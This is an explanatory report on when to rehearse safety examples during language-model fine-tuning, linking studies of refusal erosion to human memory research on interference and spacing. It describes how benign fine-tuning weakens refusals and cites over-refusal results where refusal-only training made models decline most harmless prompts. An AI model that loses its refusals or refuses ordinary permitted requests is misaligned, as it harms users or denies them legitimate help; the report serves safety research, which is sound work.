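# When to Rehearse Safety Behavior During Fine-Tuning: What Research on Spacing and Interference Suggests

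## How fine-tuning weakens safety behavior, and what rehearsal is

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of new examples so that it does a particular job better, such as writing code in a company's style or answering medical questions. Developers have usually already trained a chat model to decline harmful requests, and fine-tuning can weaken that behavior even when nothing in the new examples is harmful. A common remedy is rehearsal, also called replay, which means training the model again on examples of the earlier behavior while it learns something new.

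Most research on rehearsal concerns how much of it a model needs and which examples work best. Fewer studies address when in the run those examples should come. Psychologists have studied the corresponding question about human memory since the nineteenth century, and their findings on spacing, interference and relearning suggest hypotheses for language models. No published experiment appears to have varied only the timing of a fixed set of safety examples within one fine-tuning run. The evidence therefore comes from related work, such as experiments on other kinds of knowledge or other stages of training.

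### What happens in a fine-tuning run

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, determine those probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt *x* with a wanted answer *y*, and training changes the weights so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

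The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, so the loss is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. The formula covers only the training examples. If those are all cooking recipes, a change that makes recipes more likely lowers the loss just as well whether or not it also makes refusals less common.

Training software processes the examples in batches. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a batch as the set of examples used in one training iteration. In each update, the software uses one batch to work out which way to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves them all a little. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and a run often lasts several epochs.

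The learning rate scales how far the weights move in each update. In a typical run, it climbs to its peak over the first few percent of updates (the warmup), then falls along a cosine curve to nearly zero. An example near the end of the run therefore moves the weights much less than the same example would near the start, which makes it harder to compare early and late rehearsal.

Many fine-tuning runs leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank (the width of the narrow matrices) is 16, B and A together have about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Fine-tuning this way takes fewer computing resources, but it can still weaken the model's safety behavior.

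### How developers train refusal and measure it

Models also learn to refuse through fine-tuning. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) describe how developers usually do this. They collect prompts that are harmful or need careful handling and pair them with the intended responses, which are often refusals. They then train the model on the pairs directly or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. This can take little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the training mix and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

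Researchers measure the result with two error rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model complies with, usually as judged by another model. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that it refuses. Tests of over-refusal use prompts that only look dangerous. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program.

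Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five Arabic-capable models on refusals only. Three were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 updates, and the other two within 30. Sets of safety examples therefore normally include both refusals and helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful.

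### The erosion of refusal

The effect of fine-tuning on safety became a research topic in 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models for one epoch on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions. After fine-tuning, the share of answers that a judge model gave the worst of five harmfulness scores rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The researchers suggested that the models might have forgotten their earlier safety training, or that being helpful and being harmless might be inherently in tension, but did not decide between these explanations.

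Newer models show the same weakness, though not after every kind of training. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models from five harmless datasets. In 84 of the 138, the attack success rate rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of the damage came from general instruction data. Alpaca caused a rise of that size in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, while school mathematics problems did so in only one model. An experiment on the timing of rehearsal therefore needs task data that erodes refusal, because otherwise there is no loss for rehearsal to prevent.

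Safety behavior also starts to erode early. Cao and colleagues tracked runs from checkpoint to checkpoint, and in those that ended with weaker refusal, attack success rose 22 points over 200 updates, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 updates. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report a more extreme case, in which attack success rose from near zero to as much as 85.7% after only 100 harmless examples. LoRA reduced this early damage, but less so as the training data grew. A few safety examples restored refusal. This last result suggests that later rehearsal can often repair early damage, in which case the damage alone is not a reason to rehearse early.

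### Four choices in rehearsal

Anyone who adds safety examples to a run must decide how many to use, which ones, what loss to train them with, and when to present them. Experiments often change several of these choices at once.

The number of safety examples is the most studied aspect of rehearsal. *GR-SAP* (2026) defines a mixing ratio *r*, so that a training set of N examples contains rN safety examples, and uses 0.1 by default. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes runs with 100 to 2,500 safety examples mixed at random into the task data, and models trained with more of them were generally safer. Pham and colleagues added random safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples. Attack success fell from about 51% with 50 safety examples to about 7% with 1,000, though adding too many also caused over-refusal. Qi and colleagues, however, found almost no benefit from using more than 250 safety examples in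 their Alpaca run on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmful share of responses was 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, compared with 31.8% after fine-tuning without safety examples and 5.5% before fine-tuning.

Part of that disagreement may come from the choice of examples. *DataRx* (2026) reports that mixing in safety data at random gives highly inconsistent results. With 150 safety examples, Pham and colleagues reduced attack success to about 20% by choosing refusals of harmful requests spread evenly across categories of harm, compared with 27% when the examples were chosen at random.

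The training loss determines what the model learns from each chosen example. The basic method trains the model to produce the written refusal, using the formula given earlier. An alternative, which Alssum and colleagues found to be the best of the methods they compared, stores the raw output scores that the safe model produced before fine-tuning and penalizes the squared difference between those scores and the current ones. This trains the model to preserve its earlier behavior, including any faults.

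The remaining factor is timing, the subject of this report. To isolate its effect, an experimenter has to hold the other three factors fixed, and it is easy to change the amount by accident. When safety examples are mixed in at random, using fewer of them also lengthens the gaps between them, so an effect attributed to amount may be partly due to spacing.

### A running example

The example used throughout is a fine-tuning run with 5,000 task examples and 500 safety examples, trained in batches of 16 for three epochs. These sizes come from a replay experiment in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026). Of the 500 safety examples, 350 are refusals of harmful requests and 150 are helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful.

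One epoch covers 5,500 examples, which takes 344 updates at 16 examples per batch, with the last batch partly filled. Three epochs take 1,032 updates. Each safety example appears three times, so the rehearsal budget is 1,500 presentations.

The usual practice is to shuffle everything together. As a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Explanation for shuffle in Dataloader* explains, the software reorders the complete dataset once per epoch and then cuts it into batches. Safety examples make up one eleventh of the data, which gives:

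- an average of 16 × 500/5,500, or about 1.5, safety examples per batch
- a chance of about (10/11)¹⁶, or 22%, that a batch contains none

A particular safety example, such as a refusal to help with credit card fraud, appears once per epoch at a random position, so it returns after 344 updates on average. It returns almost at once if it falls at the end of one epoch and the start of the next, but after nearly 690 updates if it falls at the start of one and the end of the next. The same run rehearses refusal as a behavior much more often, since 78% of updates include at least one safety example and the longest stretch without any is typically four or five updates.

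"Spacing" can therefore mean the gap between repeats of one example or the gap between rehearsals of the behavior, and in this run the first is more than 200 times as long as the second. Which gap matters depends on what the model learns from a safety example. If it mostly memorizes the answer to that one prompt, the 344-update gap between repeats matters. If every refusal strengthens refusing in general, ordinary shuffling already rehearses the behavior almost continuously, and a more spaced schedule would have to group the safety examples, with stretches of pure task training between groups.

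### Five schedules with the same budget

The 1,500 safety presentations would fill about 94 batches on their own, and the 15,000 task presentations about 938. Five of the many possible arrangements are enough to compare the main ideas. In the two block schedules below, each block contains half of the 500 safety examples, so each example appears in every second block.

| Schedule | Arrangement | Average updates between repeats of one example | Task-only updates between rehearsals | Task-only updates after the last rehearsal |
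|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first | 94 safety updates, then all task data | about 31 | none | 938 |
| Evenly mixed | one or two safety examples in every batch | about 344 | none | none |
| Regular blocks | six blocks of about 16 safety updates, equally far apart | about 406 | about 188 each time | none |
| Growing gaps | the same six blocks, each gap twice the one before | from about 120 to about 760 | about 30, 61, 121, 242 and 484 | none |
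| All last | all task data, then 94 safety updates | about 31 | none | none |

Both block schedules begin and end with safety examples, so they differ only in how the gaps between those examples grow. The all-first and all-last schedules are massed in either sense of the word, and they differ in how much task training follows the safety examples.

Even with an equal budget, the learning rate can make the comparison unfair. Suppose the run uses a 3% warmup and cosine decay. Under the all-last schedule, the learning rate has dropped to about 2% of its peak by the first safety batch, and it keeps falling. Summed over the 94 safety updates, the learning rate is less than a hundredth of the total under the all-first schedule. If late rehearsal did badly in such a run, the cause might be the low learning rate rather than the order of the material.

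Blocks could also make the model refuse every request. Zbib and colleagues saw this happen after 10 to 30 updates on refusals alone, which is about the length of one or two blocks here. The 150 helpful answers should reduce this risk, but probably won't remove it.

Zbib and colleagues prepared training files in four orders (harmless examples first, refusals first, interleaved and random) and found no consistent advantage for any of them. But their software reshuffled the data by default, so the order in the file did not fix the order of the updates. Their null result on safety behavior therefore can't settle whether timing matters. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this problem in its mixed runs by strictly alternating harmful and harmless prompts and using a trainer that reads the file in order without shuffling. It compared sets of prompts, not schedules, but the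 same method would give a truly evenly mixed run.

### Two moments of testing

A developer who wants to release the model without further changes will test it at the end of the run. Someone who publishes the weights, or sells fine-tuning as a service, also has reason to test it after a customer has fine-tuned it further. The best rehearsal schedule may differ between the two cases.

The reason is the retention interval, the amount of training between the last rehearsal and the test. At the end of the run, the interval is zero updates for all last and 938 for all first, so all last has something like the advantage of a student who crams on the morning of the exam. If a customer then trains for another 938 updates without any safety examples, the intervals become 938 and 1,876. All last still has the shorter interval, but it is now half as long as the other rather than zero, so any lasting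 benefit of spaced practice could show up in the test results.

Two models that look equally safe after one round of fine-tuning can differ after the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made copies of one partly trained model and gave each a different final stretch of pretraining, the long initial training on general text. One copy got web text and another got text about safety. After identical supervised fine-tuning, their refusal rates were within about one percentage point of each other. Both then went through the same further training on pairs of better and worse answers. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24 in the safety-text copy. The safety text had this protective effect only when it came last in pretraining.

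*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) makes the distinction by testing safety separately after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after further harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. Both studies measure safety behavior, but they vary timing within pretraining. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the final stretch was 500 million tokens, far more than 500 short examples shown three times.

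## Retroactive interference: how later learning displaces earlier learning

Retroactive interference is the loss of earlier learning caused by later learning. For example, a person who memorizes a new phone number may no longer be able to recall the old one. Fine-tuning that weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests looks similar. If networks and people forget for similar reasons, psychologists' findings about when later learning does the most damage could help determine when to rehearse safety behavior.

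### Two answers to one cue

In the standard experiment, participants learn a list of word pairs, called A–B, until they can recall each B word when shown its A word. They then learn an A–C list, which pairs the same A words with new words. If the A–B list paired "table" with "river", the A–C list might pair "table" with "candle". Participants then see the A words again and try to recall the B words. A control group never learns the A–C list, and the difference in recall between the groups measures the interference.

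However, someone who answers "candle" may have forgotten "river", or may still know it but give "candle" because it is the stronger answer. To address this problem, Barnes and Underwood (1959) showed participants the A words while they were learning the A–C list and asked for both partners, as MacLeod describes in *Interference theory*, a history of this research. Recall of the C words rose with practice and recall of the B words fell, eventually to about half.

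Since participants could give both answers, competition between the two can't fully explain the loss. Barnes and Underwood compared the loss to extinction, in which an animal stops making a response that no longer earns a reward but has not forgotten how to make it. Something like this may happen to refusal. Cao and colleagues found that the internal activity of their fine-tuned models still showed whether a prompt was harmful, even as refusal degraded.

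### Decay, interference and similarity

In 1924, Jenkins and Dallenbach tested the older view that memories fade with disuse. Two students living in the laboratory learned lists of nonsense syllables by day and by night, then tried to recall them after a period of either sleep or waking. They remembered more after sleep. Decay alone doesn't predict this difference, since equal time had passed, but interference does, because people learn little that is new while asleep. Decay may still contribute, as MacLeod points out, but it can't be measured by itself because nobody can switch off a person's mental activity for long enough.

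Researchers had more trouble determining how similar the new material must be to impair memory. In 1920 Robinson had 15 people study four-digit numbers for three minutes and then spend three minutes on one of five activities. Of these, only studying more numbers made recall considerably worse. In 1925 Skaggs also found that similar material interfered most, but that even algebra problems impaired memory for nonsense syllables.

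In *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, Wixted (2004) concludes that later learning interferes with earlier memories through two processes. In cue overload, a single cue leads to several competing answers, as in the A–B, A–C experiment. In general disruption, forming new memories disrupts recent ones, whatever the new memories are about. Wixted thinks general disruption causes most everyday forgetting. Sleeping after learning a list of syllables protects memory of the list, even though most of what a person would have learned while awake has nothing to do with it.

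### Does new learning do most harm early?

On this account, memories need time to stabilize, a process called consolidation, and new learning does the most harm before consolidation is complete. Müller and Pilzecker reported the original evidence in 1900. Their participants studied six pairs of syllables and then another list, either 17 seconds or six minutes later. An hour and a half after that, only the participants who had started the second list after 17 seconds showed impaired memory for the pairs.

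Drug studies provide less obvious support. Alcohol and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) make it harder to form new memories, but people who take them remember what they learned just beforehand better than people who take a placebo or nothing. Wixted attributes this to there being fewer new memories to interfere with the earlier ones. Experiments have not ruled out the alternative that alcohol strengthens consolidation directly. But if it did, it should also help people remember what they learn after drinking, as glucose does, and it instead makes them remember less.

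The evidence from word lists is weaker. In a 1977 review, Wickelgren found that almost all the A–B, A–C studies showed no effect of the delay before the A–C list. Wixted objects that several of these studies compared only two times for learning the A–C list, immediately after the original learning and immediately before the test. Interference could be strong at both times, because early learning disrupts consolidation and late learning leaves competing answers fresh in memory. Studies that also included a time in between tend to support this. In Sisson's 1939 experiment, people recalled a list better when they learned the interfering list 24 hours later, halfway to the test, than when they learned it right after the first list or right before the test.

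Wixted finds the same pattern in a 1956 study by Newton and Wickens, but that study's two companion experiments, which used unrelated pairs for the later list, showed interference increasing steadily as the delay lengthened. Consolidation does not predict this increase, and Wixted knows of no interference theory that does. The case for early vulnerability therefore depends mainly on studies of sleep and drugs and on the short-interval experiments.

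If networks also consolidated what they learned, the first task updates after a block of safety examples would be the most likely to displace what those examples taught. A developer would then want to rehearse each new safety example soon after training on it, and could wait longer before rehearsing it again once the model had retained it for a while.

### The forgetting curve

The shape of forgetting over time is another argument for consolidation. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who began the experimental study of memory in the 1870s and 1880s, memorized rows of nonsense syllables and relearned them after intervals of up to 31 days. He measured retention by savings, the share of the original effort that relearning no longer required. If a row takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn, savings are 20%.

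Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, with Dros as the only participant. Dros spent about 70 hours learning and relearning 69 lists of 104 syllables each. The table gives savings for Ebbinghaus and Dros.

| Time since learning | Ebbinghaus | Dros |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
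| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

The curves are very similar except at 31 days, where two participants in an earlier German replication also did far better than Dros, with savings of 20% and 26%. Dros had to learn all the 31-day lists near the start of the experiment, which may have hurt retention. Between learning and relearning one of those lists, Dros studied 23 to 33 others, and the exact number was almost unrelated to savings. But Murre and Dros could not properly separate the effect of intervening lists from the effect of time, because the number of lists increased with time.

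Ebbinghaus lost about a quarter of his savings between 20 minutes and one hour, but only about a sixth between day 6 and day 31. An exponential curve, R(t) = ae^(−bt), cannot fit both losses, because it falls by the same fraction in every equal stretch of time. If he had kept losing a quarter every 40 minutes, he would have had almost nothing left after a day. A power curve, R(t) = at^(−b), falls by a smaller fraction in each successive stretch, and Wixted reports that such curves fit human forgetting much better. We would expect this pattern if surviving memories become harder to disrupt.

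Average forgetting would also slow down if some memories were sturdier from the start, because the fragile ones would go first, even if no memory became sturdier over time. Murre and Dros saw something like this. Over time, Dros forgot syllables in the middle of a row but hardly any at the end, and they suggest that this mixture accounts for part of the curve's shape. A slowing curve is therefore compatible with consolidation but does not prove it.

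### Catastrophic forgetting in networks

Neural networks can forget far more abruptly than people. McCloskey and Cohen showed this in 1989 by teaching a small network to add. They trained it on the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it only on the 17 that include a two. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones problems fell from 100% to 20% within the first five passes through the twos. After five more passes it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of them right. Training on the twos damaged even its answers to 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

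McCloskey and Cohen also gave a network the A–B, A–C task, with an extra input indicating which list it should answer from. After an amount of A–C training that left people remembering about half of the B words, the network remembered almost none. Changing the learning rate, adding hidden units (the network's internal processing elements), training longer on the A–B list and freezing some of the weights did not solve the problem. But when McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on both lists together, it learned every pair. The network could therefore store all the pairs, and whether it kept them depended on the order of training. These experiments concern arithmetic and word pairs rather than safety, but they are why researchers started rehearsing old examples in networks.

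Later networks often forget less completely. McRae and Hetherington (1993) found that pretraining a network on a broad sample of a subject reduced interference when it then learned new items one after another. *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024), which returns to the word-pair task, reports that networks with much more capacity than they need can learn new material and still remember the old. Chat models have both advantages, which may be why fine-tuning often weakens their refusals without eliminating them, but spare capacity doesn't guarantee protection.

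### How one update interferes with another

Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Replay in Deep Learning*, trace catastrophic forgetting to a simple cause: a network learns by changing its weights, and some of those weights were important for what it learned earlier. A little calculus makes this more precise. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. In the simplest kind of training, an update on task data moves the weights by −η g_task, where η is the learning rate and g_task is the gradient of the task loss. For a small step, the safety loss changes by approximately:

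ΔL_safe ≈ −η (g_task · g_safe)

The dot product multiplies the task and safety gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the task update also lowers the safety loss, and if it is negative, the update raises it. If it is zero, the update has almost no effect on safety.

A toy model with two weights, w = (0.4, 0.4), computes a refusal score by multiplying each weight by its input and adding the results. A harmful prompt has inputs (1, 1) and should score 1. A harmless task prompt has inputs (1, 0) and should score 0. The loss for each prompt is half the squared error, so its gradient is the error times the inputs.

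- The harmful prompt scores 0.8, an error of −0.2, so its loss is 0.02 and its gradient is (−0.2, −0.2).
- The task prompt scores 0.4, an error of 0.4, so its gradient is (0.4, 0).
- The dot product is −0.08. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that one task update raises the safety loss by 0.008.

The update changes the weights to (0.36, 0.4). The harmful prompt now scores 0.76 and its loss is 0.0288, so the true increase is 0.0088. The extra 0.0008 comes from curvature, which the formula leaves out. One safety update then raises the harmful prompt's score to 0.808, slightly above where it began, but it also moves the task prompt's score from 0.36 back to 0.384, which undoes some of the new learning.

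Curvature matters more when the model starts with no error on the harmful prompt. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the prompt scores exactly 1 and its gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no damage, but a task update still lowers the score to 0.95. Rehearsing the prompt before that update would have achieved nothing, because there was no error to correct. Real safety examples seldom have a loss of exactly zero, but rehearsing one teaches the model little while it still answers almost perfectly.

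### What makes safety behavior more vulnerable

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung et al., 2024) provides the most direct evidence on order. Ung and colleagues fine-tuned language models on safety data and on other tasks in sequence. As retroactive interference predicts, the models forgot more of their safety tuning when it came before the other task than when it came after. The two orders resemble the all-first and all-last schedules, and their retention intervals differ in the same way. The models also disproportionately forgot safety information about certain groups of people. An average attack success rate can hide such losses, so an experiment on timing should report results by category.

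The similarity between safety examples and the later task also matters, though experiments disagree about how. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports an experiment in which researchers trained versions of Llama-2-7B, which had no prior chat training, on 52,000 ordinary conversations and 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. Each version received either the safety examples whose internal representations were most similar to those of a later task, the least similar ones, or a random selection. After training on the later task, attack success across several settings was up to 10.33 points higher in the high-similarity version than in the low-similarity one, though the gap was usually smaller. The experiment varied the original safety training, not the rehearsal, so it doesn't show that dissimilar examples make the best rehearsal material.

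The same researchers found that narrow task data does more harm. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Alpaca examples from a single cluster of similar prompts, many of which asked for lists. The model's harmfulness score rose from 0 to 56%, compared with a rise to 41% when they used 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. The gradient account suggests this happens because updates from similar examples push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up, while updates from varied examples partly cancel out.

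In small networks, the worst case lies in the middle. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a two-layer network to imitate one fixed network and then another, and controlled exactly how similar the two were. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate similarity. Their explanation concerns the hidden units:

- If the tasks are nearly identical, the network reuses the unit that learned the earlier task, and the reuse does little harm because the unit barely has to change.
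- If they are unrelated, the network mostly brings an idle unit into use and leaves the trained one alone.
- If they are somewhat related, the network alters the trained unit to fit the new task and uses the idle one to make up the difference, which damages the earlier learning.

Lee and colleagues also found that mixing in old examples works very well when tasks are closely matched or unrelated, but that at intermediate similarity it can do worse than methods that restrict changes to important weights.

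These results are easier to reconcile if we separate similarity between prompts from similarity between wanted answers. In the toy model, the dot product of the two gradients equals the safety error times the task error times the overlap between the inputs. There is no interference without overlap, and when the overlap is large, the effect depends on whether the errors have the same sign. Near-identical tasks need the same answers, so training on the new task helps the old one. In the A–B, A–C experiment, the cues are identical but the answers differ, so interference is strong. For refusal, the dangerous task data would be prompts that resemble harmful requests in form but should get a helpful answer, and list-style instructions may be an example. This is only a plausible account of the disagreement, because real models are not linear, and Lee and colleagues gave each task its own output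 weights, whereas a chat model uses the same weights to refuse and comply.

### Does the loss of safety slow down?

Safety erosion appears to slow over time. Cao and colleagues measured a 9-point rise in attack success over the first 25 updates and a 13-point rise over the next 175, so the rise per update was almost five times as fast in the early stretch.

However, two measurements are too few to determine the shape of the curve. Both of Cao and colleagues' figures fit an exponential curve that levels off at about 22 points of damage, with half the remaining damage done every 34 updates. They also fit a power curve in which the damage grows with roughly the 0.43 power of the number of updates. At 938 updates, the amount of task training in the running example, the exponential curve would still be at 22 points, while the power curve would be at about 43. Longer runs with frequent tests could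 show which curve fits better.

Even a clear slowdown would not show that refusals consolidate. The toy model has no form of consolidation, yet its refusal score for the harmful prompt falls by 0.16 over the first five task updates and by only 0.10 over the next five. The damage slows because the task error shrinks as the model learns, so each update changes the weights less. In a real run, the falling learning rate also makes the updates smaller. Attack success also has a ceiling, so its rise slows when the model has few refusals left to lose.

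### Training rather than time

Model memory differs most clearly from human memory when training stops. A saved model's weights don't change, so the balance between its earlier and later learning can't shift between training runs. Weight decay, despite its name, shrinks weights only during updates. People's memories, by contrast, keep changing between study sessions. MacLeod describes a 1948 experiment by Underwood in which people learned an A–B list and then an A–C list. Five hours later they recalled the A–C list better, but after two days they recalled both equally well, because they had forgotten part of the A–C list and none of the A–B list.

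Ordinary fine-tuning also lacks anything like sleep. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain first stores a memory in and around the hippocampus, which learns quickly, and that this store then helps reinstate the memory in the neocortex. Hayes and colleagues describe evidence that replay during sleep supports this transfer, which takes at least days and sometimes years. The brain also seems to replay memories selectively, and one proposal is that it favors old memories that overlap with new ones, since those are most at risk of interference.

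There are small exceptions. Many optimizers, the programs that turn gradients into weight changes, keep a running average of recent gradients, so a safety batch keeps affecting the weights for some updates after the model has processed it. With a common setting, that effect shrinks by a tenth at each update and is mostly gone after 20 or so. The averaging spreads out the original update but does not make it more resistant to later training. After LoRA training, a developer can restore the old behavior by removing the added matrices, but the model then loses its ability to do the new task.

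Wixted's early-vulnerability argument therefore gives no reason to rehearse soon after each safety example in a network. The older point from psychology, that time matters only through what happens during it, does carry over, and it holds exactly in a network. The gradient formula offers a way to measure the interference since the last rehearsal, which is roughly the sum of −η (g_task · g_safe) over the task updates since then, with curvature adding to it.

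This suggests the hypothesis that rehearsal should depend on the amount of interfering change, not elapsed time. The number of updates is also a poor guide, because late updates at a low learning rate usually do far less damage than early ones. Training on task data that conflicts strongly with refusal would require more frequent rehearsal than training on data that hardly affects it, even in runs of the same length. The hypothesis would be wrong if a short run and a long run with equal accumulated interference needed clearly different amounts of rehearsal to keep the same attack success rate.

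## The spacing effect: how far apart repetitions should be

The spacing effect is the finding that people usually remember material better after studying it in separate sessions than after studying it for the same total time in one sitting. The size of the effect depends on the gap between sessions and the delay between the last session and the test. For a fine-tuning run with a fixed rehearsal budget, the equivalent question is whether the same safety examples preserve refusal behavior better when more task training separates them.

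### Short and long gaps in human memory

*Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) combined 317 experiments in which people studied words, facts or passages and later tried to recall them. In 271 comparisons with equal study time, people recalled 36.7% of material repeated back to back (massed) and 47.3% of material repeated after a gap (spaced). Spacing had no effect or reduced recall in only 12 of these comparisons.

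In those figures, an item counts as "massed" only if it stays in view without a break or comes back within a second. If people read through a list of 20 words and then start again, every word counts as spaced, because other words come between its two appearances. By this definition, even the all-first schedule in the running example spaces its examples, since about 31 updates separate the repeats of each one. The benefit of nearly 11 points is therefore most relevant to a developer who shows the model the same safety example several times in a row.

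Rehearsal schedules differ mainly in whether the gaps are short or long, and there the human results depend on when the test comes.

| Time from last study to test | Shorter gap | Recall | Longer gap | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute to 2 hours | 1 minute to 3 hours | 54% | 2 to 28 days | 36% |
| 2 to 28 days | 11 to 29 seconds | 26% | 1 day | 53% |
| 30 days or more | 1 minute to 3 hours | 27% | 29 to 168 days | 50% |

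These averages come from different experiments, some harder than others, and the last row is based on only 14 results. But single experiments that tried several gaps show a similar pattern, in which a gap can be too long as well as too short. In one of them, people tested after 168 days recalled 33% of the material with a gap of one day, 56% with a gap of 28 days and 45% with a gap of 168 days.

We can learn little about spacing by comparing the all-first and all-last schedules, because they differ mainly in the retention interval. Cepeda and colleagues make a similar point about cramming, which its advocates probably compare with studying days or weeks before the exam.

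### The best gap depends on when the test comes

Few of those experiments used long delays. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) tested them in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, with 1,354 people recruited online. Each person learned 32 obscure facts, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway), until they had answered every question correctly once. After a gap of between three minutes and 105 days, they went through the questions twice more and saw the right answer each time. The final test came 7, 35, 70 or 350 days later.

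All participants got the same amount of review. In some earlier studies, participants reviewed until they knew everything again, so those who had waited longer and forgotten more got more practice. A fine-tuning experiment would have the same flaw if the model rehearsed after each gap until the attack success rate fell back to its earlier level.

| Retention interval | Best gap | Best gap as share of retention interval | Gain in recall over no gap |
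|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

The best gaps in the table come from smooth curves fitted to the results, while the gains are for the best gap the researchers actually tested, relative to no gap. As the retention interval grew, the best gap also grew, but more slowly. Gaps that were too long hurt retention less than gaps that were too short.

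To summarize the results, the researchers fitted a forgetting curve whose shape depends on the gap:

recall = A(bt + 1)^(−R)

Here *t* is the number of days since the second session, A is recall immediately after it, R is the rate of forgetting and *b* is a constant. As the gap grows, A falls from 1 toward 0.76. R also falls at first, reaches its lowest point at a gap of about a month and then rises slowly. Cepeda and colleagues note that other formulas fit the data about as well.

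This explains how massed practice can lead to better recall than spaced practice on an immediate test but worse recall on a delayed one. People who return after a long gap have forgotten more, so a review of fixed length leaves them knowing less at the end of it, but they then forget more slowly. With the fitted values, recall right after the second session is 100% with no gap and 93% with a 21-day gap. The two curves cross after six or seven days, and by day 35 recall is 51% with no gap and 67% with the 21-day gap. The figures for immediate recall are extrapolations, because nobody in the experiment took the final test sooner than a week after the review.

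The human ratios in the table aren't a sound basis for choosing a gap measured in updates. But if a developer did apply them, and a customer trained the released model for another 938 updates, the gap would be 8% to 43% of that, or about 75 to 400 updates. Usual practice already falls within this range. Ordinary shuffling returns each safety example after 344 updates on average, and the regular blocks leave about 188 task updates between rehearsals of the behavior. So the ratios would give the developer little reason to change the usual practice. It matters more whether a longer gap makes a network forget more slowly afterward, because otherwise the curves can never cross.

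### More repetitions or longer gaps

Cepeda's group held the amount of study constant and let the total time vary. In practice the total time is often fixed, so more repetitions mean shorter gaps. In *Optimizing Learning Efficiency*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off with nearly 1,600 people learning Indonesian words. Each session had 72 trials and 12 target words. Depending on the group, each word appeared two, three, four or six times, with average gaps of 36, 24, 18 or 12 trials respectively. Other material filled the remaining trials.

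More repetitions led to higher accuracy on the final test, even though the gaps between them were shorter. Each extra repetition added about 9 percentage points for easy words and 14 for hard ones. In that first experiment, the filler trials were also Indonesian words, so people with fewer repetitions had more words to learn. When the researchers used arithmetic problems as filler instead, the gains were about 5 and 11 points.

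The test came about two minutes after the session, and short gaps usually do well on tests that soon. The target words took up 24 of the 72 trials in the two-repetition group and all 72 in the six-repetition group, so the study also varied the total amount of rehearsal. It therefore suggests that amount can matter more than spacing when the test is immediate, but it doesn't show how to spread out a fixed amount. The larger gains for hard words suggest that some safety examples may deserve a larger share of rehearsal than others.

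With a fixed budget, a developer can still trade variety for repetition. In the running example, showing 250 safety examples six times would use the same 1,500 presentations as showing 500 three times, and each of the 250 would return about twice as often. But the wider selection may well be better for teaching a model to refuse requests it has never seen, which isn't a concern when the test covers the same 12 words as the lesson.

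### Explanations for the effect, and their counterparts in training

Psychologists disagree about why spacing works. Three of their explanations are useful here because each depends on something a network may or may not have.

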